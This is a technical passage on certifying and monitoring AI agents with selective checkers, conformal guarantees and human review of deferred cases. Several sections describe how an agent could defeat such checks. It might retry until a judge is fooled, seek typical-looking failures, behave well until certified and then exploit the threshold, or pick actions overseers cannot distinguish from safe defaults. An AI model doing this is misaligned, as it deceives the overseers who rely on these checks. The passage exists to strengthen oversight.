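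The operator can restore exchangeability for retries by treating the whole loop as one case. The operator fixes the agent, the threshold and the maximum number of attempts, runs the loop on a random sample of tasks, and has people label the outcomes it finally accepts. If the usual 299 acceptances include no false one, they certify a 1% limit for the whole loop. Training the agent further or raising the maximum, say from 50 attempts to 100, requires new labels.

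### Accepting only typical outcomes

Taylor and colleagues propose "conservative concepts" as a response to this kind of search. They imagine showing a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make a screwdriver. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also admit extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to produce. The narrowest rule admits only the 10,000 screwdrivers already seen, so the system can't make a new one. A conservative concept lies between the two and admits fairly average screwdrivers.

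The approach gives up some good outcomes to avoid bad ones. In the MIRI talk's example, the system might judge that "some perfectly good sandwiches are inadmissible", but it wouldn't accept toxic ones. According to the talk, such edge cases will probably become more common as systems search wider ranges of solutions than people can consider. A checker that can defer loses fewer good outcomes, because it sends unusual ones to the user, who can still accept them.

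Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the range of possible rules with numbers. Someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. Four readings fit:

- all odd numbers
- odd numbers from 3 to 19
- prime numbers from 3 to 19
- only 3, 5, 13 and 19

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the conservative concept could be defined as the cases that are unambiguously positive, which connects it to the consistent selective strategy. With all four readings on the list, a checker accepts only the four numbers it has already seen. Without the last reading, it also accepts 7, 11 and 17, and defers on 9 and 23. So how conservative the checker is depends on which narrow readings somebody leaves off the list.

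Good examples might replace a long list of prohibitions. Arbital describes a system that must make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things. Showing it a burrito poisoned with botulinum may not teach it to avoid ricin, and also showing it one poisoned with ricin may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. A rule that stays close to the five good burritos might exclude all three poisons without anyone thinking of them.

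The same idea can apply to the agent's methods. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, because that is how people usually do it. If it needed an unusual step, it could flag the step and ask the user before taking it. A computer agent could likewise ask before editing a report in a way that no approved run has used.

### Who decides what is typical?

The checker has to learn what counts as typical. A report saved under a new name has typical figures, layout and length but an atypical name. Whether the checker defers depends on whether its measure of typicality includes names. If the measure includes every detail, all outcomes are atypical, since no earlier report was saved at the same minute.

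Taylor and colleagues recognise the difficulty and suggest reducing each example to its important features and adding an anomaly detector, but the program that extracts the features may itself rate strange objects as normal. They also doubt whether "conservative" concepts form a natural category. Arbital adds that the concept must apply to the burrito itself and not to pictures of it, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one. It also warns that a powerful search may find a loophole in whatever the system counts as conservative.

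As a rough calculation, suppose 2% of failed attempts fool the judge and a filter for typicality lets through 5% of those, so that 0.1% of failed attempts get past both. If errors are independent, the filter reduces the chance that at least one of 50 failed attempts is accepted from 64% to 5%, but after 1,000 failed attempts the chance is back up to 63%. The filter is worth having because an agent that simply retries will need about 20 times as many attempts to fool the system, but an agent that searches for typical-looking failures will need far fewer than that.

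One commenter on the Arbital page asked whether a conservative concept is just a simple classifier that avoids false positives, and another proposed training with a penalty 100 times as large for false positives as for false negatives. The first was told that all classifiers are meant to avoid false positives, so anyone proposing one has to explain how it will do so when the examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. This seems right, because if no poisoned burrito appears in training, the rules "a burrito" and "a burrito that isn't poisoned" both produce zero false positives there, and the larger penalty doesn't favor either rule. The second commenter also thought that anything distinctive about the idea must come from detecting ambiguity, as in KWIK learning. If so, the idea also needs the true rule to be on the list of candidate rules, as KWIK does.

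Christiano (2016), an alignment researcher, made a different objection on the same site. Suppose the developers have a process that can actually judge whether something is a burrito, and they reward the agent when its product passes. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, the agent will learn it on its own, because making definite burritos is a safe way to earn the reward, and the developers won't need to build in conservatism.

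Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Taylor's co-authors, asked whether this assumes a judge that the agent can't tamper with, or fool with a poison its builders didn't know about. Christiano answered that the judge may need to be only modestly more powerful than the agent. If it examines 1% of burritos, it can use 50 times the resources that went into making each one, and total resource use rises by only half.

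They were discussing different errors. An agent rewarded by a good judge has a reason to avoid outcomes that the judge might reject, so Christiano's argument covers the agent's own carelessness, but not outcomes that the judge wrongly accepts, since those earn the reward too. Checking 1% of outcomes with a much stronger judge would help find them, but the other 99% would reach the user without that check.

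### Alarms during a run

The remaining methods deal with sequences of steps or tasks. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, monitor an agent while it works. A verifier, such as a language model, scores the run after each step, and the system raises an alarm if the scores look much more like those of a failed run than a successful one. After step t, it computes

M_t = p₀(S₁, …, S_t) / p₁(S₁, …, S_t)

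where S₁ to S_t are the scores so far, and p₀ and p₁ are the densities of such sequences in failed and successful runs. In practice, a simple classifier estimates this ratio from labelled runs. If the ratio ever exceeds a threshold c, the system flags the run.

To set the threshold c, the operator takes other successful runs and records the highest value M_t reached in each. The operator then uses a binomial bound to choose one of these maximums as c, so that for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets, at most a fraction α of successful runs will ever trigger an alarm. With α and δ both at 5%, this requires at least 59 successful runs. The guarantee covers checks after every step, however long the run lasts, because c is set using each run's maximum. It assumes that runs are independent and that new successful runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

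Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six data sets. On HotpotQA, with a 40% limit on false alarms, it flagged 78% of failed runs and 31% of successful ones. Flagging every run in which the verifier's own score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of failures but also flagged 60% of successes. On mathematics problems, stopping flagged runs early preserved 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens.

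The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. On HotpotQA, 22% of the failed runs went unflagged. Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the two hypotheses would limit missed failures instead. A goal checker needs that version. The checker would accept a run only after strong evidence of success, and the guarantee would limit the share of failed runs it ever accepts.

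The swapped version also suggests a way to calibrate for retries with fewer runs. The operator could let the agent make all 50 attempts at each calibration task, record the highest score among the failed attempts, and set the threshold from those maximums. The operator can use the same runs to choose any threshold, as long as the agent doesn't see the verdicts. If it does, its later attempts depend on the threshold, and the operator has to test the complete loop as described above.

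### Harmful actions on a phone

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to single actions, such as a tap on "Send". A model called the Guardian estimates the risk of each action a phone agent proposes. If the risk is below a calibrated threshold, the phone carries out the action. Otherwise a second model decides whether to ask the user, stop, or send the agent back to reconsider. The system also fixes the user's instruction at the start and treats any text on the screen as evidence, so that a malicious pop-up can't replace the goal.

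If calibration and new steps are exchangeable, the expected share of steps that are both harmful and carried out automatically is at most α. This is a limit on generalized risk, although Feng and colleagues sometimes describe it as if it applied only to executed steps.

On 1,075 held-out steps with a 5% limit, the phone executed 90% of steps automatically, and 2.4% of all steps were harmful and executed. The results on Harm-150, a set of 150 risky phone tasks written by people, are harder to interpret. Harmful executed actions made up 4.37% of all steps with CORA, compared with 3.58% for the phone agent AutoGLM without it. Among executed steps alone, the published rates are 5.34% and 6.42%. The comparison reverses because the guarded system executed 80% of steps and AutoGLM only 44%. (The figures don't fit together exactly, since 3.58% divided by 44% is 8.1%.)

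Sending the agent back to reconsider is itself a retry. The limit applies to each proposed step, so a task that takes 50 proposals at a 1% limit may produce 0.5 harmful actions on average. Harm also depends on what happens after a deferral. When Feng and colleagues replaced the second model with fixed rules, executed harm exceeded 8% at every threshold they tried, above the 5% limit.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

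Both methods above fix their thresholds before use, whereas an e-process accumulates evidence during use. It works like the wealth of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis, at odds that would be fair or unfavorable to the gambler if the hypothesis were true. By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1/20 chance of reaching $20, however long the betting continues.

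This method solves the previous section's problem of repeated audits. To test whether the share of false acceptances has risen from 1% to 5%, the operator multiplies the wealth by 5 (5%/1%) for each audited acceptance that proves false and by 0.96 (95%/99%) for each correct one. An alarm set to go off when the wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so while the false share stays at or below 1%. If the share is 5% from the start, the alarm takes an average of between 73 and 112 audits to go off.

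The wealth shrinks while the false share is acceptable, so a test that has run for months is slow to detect a rise. The operator can start a new test every week for 13 weeks, keep the old ones running, and raise the alarm level to 260. The chance of any false alarm over the 13 weeks is then at most 13/260, or 5%, compared with 44% for the weekly tests of 132 acceptances. If the false share jumps to 5% at the start of a week, that week's test detects it after 135 to 174 audits on average.

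Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, use e-processes to decide which outputs to release. Their setting is a specialist model, such as a hospital's question-answering system, that keeps learning while in use. A fixed program checks its outputs, and the operator wants the error rate among released outputs to stay below a limit α at every moment. Their method works as follows:

1. List candidate confidence thresholds in advance. Khosravi and Huo use 15.
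2. Give each threshold its own wealth, which bets against the hypothesis that its error rate is at least α. Correct outputs that pass the threshold increase the wealth, and wrong ones reduce it.
3. Certify a threshold when its wealth reaches a level that allows for the number of thresholds tested.
4. Release outputs that pass the loosest certified threshold. Until one is certified, release nothing.

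The bets remain valid even if the model learns from every earlier round, as long as the model and its confidence score are fixed before each new verdict. But certification can be slow, because with 15 thresholds and δ = 0.05 the wealth has to reach 600. By the paper's betting formula, that takes about 2,300 correct outputs in a row for a 5% limit and about 63,000 for a 1% limit. The theory also permits larger bets, which would reduce these figures to 247 and 1,270, but each wrong output would halve the wealth. Labelled cases from before deployment can count towards the total.

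The theorem also allows the error rate to exceed α by an amount that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of released outputs. Even a simple Hoeffding bound that holds at a single time has a margin of 3.9 percentage points at N = 1,000, and a bound that holds at all times needs a wider margin. A 1% limit therefore guarantees little until the system has released many thousands of outputs.

In 480 test streams built from eight sets of specialist questions, the observed error rate never exceeded its limit. In the main comparison, with limits of 5% to 25%, the system released about 53% of outputs on average. The error rate also stayed within its limit in 100 streams from models that kept training and in 160 streams that presented the questions in deliberately difficult orders. But the system released nothing in 9 of the 16 difficult settings, which contradicts the claim in the paper's summary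 that it never refuses altogether.

None of these tests involved a model trained to exploit the confidence score, and the theorem doesn't cover such a model. It assumes that the loosest safe threshold never becomes stricter during a certification period, apart from limited drift. A model that answered well until certification and then learned to give confident wrong answers would break this assumption. The simpler version of the method never withdraws a certificate, so every output it released from then on could be wrong. The other version starts again at fixed intervals, and each restart uses up roughly 100 to 400 rounds.

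The need for feedback is another obstacle for goal judgments. The standard method checks every output, including those it withholds. If the verdict arrives before release, the operator can withhold the failures and doesn't need a threshold. The method is more useful when verdicts come later or cover only a random sample, which Khosravi and Huo also allow. Checking a tenth of the outputs makes certification take up to about ten times as long. Khosravi and Huo leave open what happens if the checking program makes mistakes, as a language-model judge would.

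### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Conformal decision theory makes the weakest assumptions about the agent. The system has a single setting λ for how cautious it is, and after each case it observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1. It then updates

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the target loss and η the step size. Errors make the system more cautious, and cases without errors make it slightly less so. The theory requires a level λ̄ above which no losses occur.

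For a goal checker, λ could be the confidence needed for a verdict, with everything deferred once λ reaches 1. Take a target of 1%, a step size of 0.05 and a starting threshold of 0.9. Each error raises the threshold by 0.0495, and each case without an error lowers it by 0.0005. The threshold can't go above 1.05, because the checker makes no errors once it passes 1. Adding up all the changes therefore gives

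total errors ≤ 0.01 × cases + (1 − 0.9)/0.05 + 1

After 1,000 cases, there can be at most 13 errors. This limit follows from simple arithmetic, so it holds whatever the agent does, even if the agent studies the threshold and chooses its outcomes to defeat it.

The guarantee limits generalized risk, which is errors as a share of all cases, with deferrals counted as cases without an error. After an error, 99 deferrals bring the threshold back to where it was. An agent could therefore fool the checker once in every 100 cases and have the other 99 deferred. Generalized risk would be 1%, even though every verdict was wrong. A very good checker has the opposite problem, because its threshold keeps falling until the checker makes errors or decides every case.

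Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use this update to control an agent's actions. The agent rates how useful each possible action would be. Several weaker models, the overseers, also rate each action and a safe default, such as doing nothing. The penalty Δ for an action is the total difference between the overseers' ratings of that action and of the default. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

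usefulness − λΔ

and updates λ after observing the loss. The guarantee requires the default to be harmless and every other action to have a penalty above zero. If the overseers rate a harmful action exactly like the default, no value of λ will prevent it. A tiny penalty is nearly as bad. If the action gains 1 point of usefulness and has a penalty of 0.01, λ must reach 100. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, the bound then allows 1,001 losses beyond the target rate. An agent that searches for actions the overseers can't distinguish from the default will push the system towards this case. A direct threshold for deferral avoids the problem, because λ̄ is known in advance.

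Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures that records ethical violations such as deception and theft. The table gives averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

| Setting | Violations | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

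The observed rates are close to the targets, and the excess at the 5% target is within the bound for so few steps. Rates were also close to their targets in a second test, where weaker models reviewed a stronger coding agent's work.

The guarantee depends on recording losses accurately. If the operator notices only half of the false acceptances, the true error rate can settle at twice the target. Auditing a random 10% of cases avoids this bias if each error found counts as ten, but it adds a lot of noise. Overman and Bayati's bound for noisy feedback would then allow about 12 extra percentage points of error after 10,000 cases. Delays matter less, because if every loss becomes known within D cases, the bound on the total loss rises by only D.

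### Which guarantees survive an agent that optimises against them

| Method | What it limits | Over which period | Feedback needed | May the agent adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | Share of successful runs ever flagged | Every step of a run | Labelled runs before use | No |
| CORA | Harmful executed steps, as a share of all proposed steps | The next step, on average | Labelled steps before use | No |
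| Conformal Selective Acting | Error rate among released outputs, plus a shrinking margin | Every moment at once | A verdict on every output or a random sample | Yes, if certified thresholds stay safe |
| Conformal decision theory | Average loss over all cases | The long run, with an allowance for early losses | The loss after each case | Yes, in any way |

Only conformal decision theory keeps its guarantee against an agent that optimises freely against the deferral rule, because it adjusts to actual errors and can always fall back on deferring. But its guarantee is the least informative for someone who relies on the checker's verdicts, since all of them could be wrong. PQ learning also tolerates an adversary who picks the new outcomes, but it works only if the true rule is on its list, and it may defer nearly everything.

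Conformal Selective Acting can handle an agent that learns, unless the agent learns to exploit a certified threshold. E-valuator and CORA have no protection against changes in the agent. With these two methods, and with the fixed thresholds of earlier sections, the operator should limit what the agent can optimise by freezing it between certifications, capping the number of attempts, hiding the confidence scores from it, and keeping the certified checker out of its training. The operator still needs to audit a random sample of acceptances, because an agent can learn to exploit one checker by training against a similar one.

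None of the four methods suits actions that must never go wrong. Overman and Bayati say that theirs is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, and the same weakness affects every method that limits only an average. A 1% limit over 1,000 bank transfers allows ten bad ones, and an agent that can choose when to err may do so on the largest transfers. A person should approve the largest transfers individually, whatever the confidence score.

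## Handing the deferred cases to people

A person who approves bank transfers makes mistakes too, and the guarantees so far cover only the checker's verdicts. The error rate of the whole system also includes the people who judge the deferred cases:

system error = φ · R + (1 − φ) · H

Here φ is coverage, R is selective risk and H is the reviewers' error rate on deferred cases. The checker in the running example has 80% coverage and 3% selective risk. If reviewers get 5% of the deferred cases wrong, system error is 2.4% + 1.0% = 3.4%. If they get 25% wrong, it is 2.4% + 5.0% = 7.4%.

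With a system error of 7.4%, the operator would do better never to defer, because the same checker gets 6% of tasks wrong (60 in 1,000) when it has to answer everything. It gets 18% of the deferred cases wrong when it has to answer them, so deferral lowers system error only if reviewers get fewer than 18% of them wrong. Reviewers' accuracy on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how they will do on the deferred cases, which are harder.

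Inaccurate reviewers also undermine a checker that responds to distribution shift by deferring more cases. If coverage falls to 60% while selective risk stays at 3%, the checker has kept its guarantee, but reviewers who are wrong on 25% of the deferred cases bring system error to 11.8%.

Chow's rule, as stated earlier, assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is wrong with probability H, and the loss is 20 for an error and 1 for a question, asking has an expected loss of 1 + 20H. The checker should then ask only when its own verdict has a probability below 0.95 − H of being right. This threshold is 0.90 for the better reviewers (H = 0.05) and 0.70 for the worse ones (H = 0.25).

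### Measuring the reviewers

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to decide whether a company can deploy an agent. The researchers choose a confidence threshold on half of the cases, then test that fixed threshold on the other half to see whether the agent and its reviewers together meet a reliability target. In their example, agents answered 750 questions about patient records. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone (72.8% and 72.5%). To qualify at a 76% target, however, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to people, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%. If their confidence scores had been useless, both would have had to send almost half.

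No clinician reviewed the deferred cases in that study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which capped every system's reliability at 90%. They also report the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still qualify, so an operator can check whether its own reviewers are accurate enough.

An operator can avoid the assumption by drawing a random sample of tasks, sending the deferred ones to the actual reviewers, and comparing the whole system's answers with the user's informed verdicts. If the threshold was fixed beforehand, 34 errors in 1,000 tasks would give an upper limit of about 4.5% on the system's error rate, at 95% confidence. The reviewers' own answers can't serve as the labels, because the reviewers' error rate would then be zero by definition.

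One study suggests that H is high for finished computer work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent to write short programs and decide when each was ready. In 71 tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they resolved the defect in only 28 of these tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

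Half of the deferred outcomes in the running example are failures. Reviewers who missed failures at that rate, and never rejected a success, would be wrong on about 30% of deferred cases. But the participants had not been told which programs were doubtful, whereas a reviewer knows that a deferred case is. Participants readily identified faulty code when a failed test pointed to the problem.

### When the machine abstains and says so

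Telling people that the machine has abstained can also change how they judge. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. In an online survey, each clinician read descriptions of nine hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, diagnosed them and chose treatments. Patients could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each condition has its own standard treatment.

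The clinicians judged the first three patients without AI. For the other six, a random half of the clinicians saw a model's score for every condition. The other half saw the same scores, except where the model was usually wrong. In those cases they saw the message "the model defers to you", and they had to pass a check beforehand to show they understood that it meant no prediction either way. The table gives the treatment results from the revised 2026 text, and covers only the 28 predictions that the system could withhold, on which the model was right about 10% of the time.

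| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the bad predictions returned unneeded treatment to its original level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw those predictions. Missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, a statistically significant increase, and accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, which was not significant. The 2025 version reported that accuracy recovered almost fully (66% without AI, 64% with abstention) but that missed treatments rose by the same relative 35%, so the evidence is stronger for the shift toward missed treatments than for the drop in accuracy.

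Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the check, or may have given too much weight to the conditions whose scores they could see. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also differed in age, sex and profession.

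The study shows that an operator can't assume people will judge a deferred case as they would have judged it without the machine. The direction of their errors may not hold in other settings, because the participants treated no real patients and the researchers hand-picked which predictions to withhold instead of running a deferral rule. Clinicians also saw scores for only some conditions. An earlier study of animal photographs, in which the AI showed either all of its output or none, found that deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions.

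A goal checker that reports four requirements as met and one as unknown is closer to the clinical setup. Reviewers might read "unknown" as "probably fine" and accept too many failures, but nobody has tested this. The operator should measure H using the exact message that reviewers will see.

### Learning to defer

The rules in earlier sections defer when the checker is unsure, whoever receives the case. Learning to defer fits the rule to a particular expert's strengths. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write the standard objective as

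E[(1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y}]

where h(x) is the machine's answer, m is the expert's, and r(x) is 1 if the system defers. This is system error, and the best rule defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right about the case.

Learning to defer sends a case to a human reviewer when the reviewer is more likely than the checker to be right. If the checker has a 70% chance of being right about a vague instruction and the reviewer has 60%, the checker answers, despite its 30% chance of error. If the checker has a 98% chance on another case and the reviewer has 99%, the checker defers, even though its 2% chance of error is within a 3% limit. The method minimizes total errors, but it places no limit on them or on selective risk. An operator who needs a limit has to freeze the trained system and certify it on fresh cases.

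Madras and colleagues introduced the method in 2018. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag showed how to train it with a smooth loss that leads to the best rule given enough data. Their network has "defer" as an extra class, and the loss rewards choosing it on training cases that the expert got right. Later papers often claim guarantees, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) does in its subtitle, but these concern whether training finds the best rule and don't certify an error rate. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes a newer two-stage form that leaves the existing predictor unchanged and learns only when to defer, which suits an operator who already has a checker.

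Much of the work in 2026 drops the assumption that an expert's accuracy is constant. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and defers less when the expert is doing badly. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues instead model accuracy as a function of the number of cases the expert has already judged. One of their simulated experts improves from 80% to 95% accuracy and then declines towards 50%.

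Both methods were more accurate than standard learning to defer, but in tests with simulated experts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) also uses labels recorded from real annotators, who did not know that a machine would later defer to them. None of these tests would reveal the change in behaviour that Jabbour and colleagues found.

For goal judgments, an operator can get some of the benefit with a simple rule that sends questions about meaning to the user and questions about missing evidence to a technical reviewer.

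### When deferrals exceed capacity

Suppose an agent finishes 1,000 tasks a day and reviewers can handle 100. A change in conditions then raises deferrals from 50 to 400 a day. The checker's old certificate lapsed when conditions changed, so assume the operator has already recertified the checker at a 3% limit under the new ones.

| Response | Effect each day | Is the 3% limit still valid? |
|---|---|---|
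| Queue the extra cases | 300 more outcomes wait for review | Yes, if waiting outcomes count as undecided |
| Slow the agent to 250 tasks | 100 deferrals, all reviewed | Yes, if the mix of tasks stays the same |
| Loosen the threshold | The checker decides 300 more cases | No, unless the looser threshold passes its own test |

Of the two safe options, queueing settles more tasks, 700 a day against 250. But after ten working days 3,000 outcomes are waiting, and even if deferrals then return to 50 a day, the backlog takes another 60 working days to clear. A queue therefore suits a short surge of outcomes that can wait harmlessly, such as draft reports. If later tasks build on the unchecked results, slowing or stopping the agent is safer. The operator must also make sure that no queued outcome is accepted because time ran out.

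Loosening the threshold removes the backlog but causes more errors. If the checker is wrong on 18% of the extra 300 cases, it makes 54 more errors a day, and selective risk rises from 3% to 8%. An operator who used fixed-sequence testing is already using the loosest threshold the test allows.

Asking reviewers to work four times as fast has a similar effect, but the errors move into H, which makes the effect harder to see. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time went into fixing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer careful checking takes. At 10.8 minutes each, 100 cases take 18 hours to review and 400 take 72.

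*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold that minimizes total cost when deferred questions join a queue. The machine defers a question if its chance of answering correctly is below 1 − M/c, where c is the cost of an error and M is the cost of adding one more question to the queue, including the delay to later cases. If an error costs 20 and the queue is empty, M might be 1 and the threshold 0.95. If a backlog raises M to 5, the threshold falls to 0.75. When the queue is full, the machine has to answer every question.

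This policy is sensible if someone can quantify the harm from errors and delay, but it loosens the threshold when cases get harder, so it can't keep errors below a fixed limit. It also assumes that the experts are always right.

### Approval fatigue

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the best numbers on how well that evaluation holds up over a session. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of its requests for permission to act. Because most requests are safe, that rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore also had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the firm replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

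Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for that classifier, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the gap is large enough that asking a person about every command looks worse than letting the classifier decide.

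Other evidence from 2026 supports this. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

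People who review the cases a selective checker defers may stay more alert, because about half of the cases they see in the running example are real failures. The operator can test this by planting known failures among the deferred cases. If reviewers catch all of 59 planted failures, the operator can be 95% confident that they miss at most 5% of failures. At three a day, planting all 59 takes 20 working days. The operator can also use the results to check whether reviewers do worse late in a shift. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and not letting anyone approve work they benefit from.

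### What to put in the question

Claude Code users approved 97% of single actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. Plans probably need changes more often, but they also give people something to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on one line, the least informative format. A user who sees only the name of a script can't tell what it will do to their files.

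A useful question describes the outcome, names the requirement that the checker couldn't settle, and sets out the possible readings. For the sales report, it could be: "The corrected figures are in a new file, and the original still has the old ones. You asked me to correct the report and save it. Did you want the original replaced, or is a separate copy fine?" The user can answer this in seconds, and the answer rules out one of the readings. If the question were only "Is this result acceptable?", a user who assumed that the original had changed would probably say yes.

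Some further details matter:

- If evidence is missing, the question should say what the checker tried and where the reviewer can look.
- The checker should leave out its own leaning, which can sway reviewers as it swayed Rosset and colleagues' annotators.
- The message should state that "unknown" is not a sign of success or failure, although Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that this won't fully prevent the misreading.
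- The user needs a way to say that neither reading is right, since the true one may be missing from the list.
- For an action that hasn't happened yet, the question should say whether it can be undone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the agent should pause, not proceed, if nobody answers.
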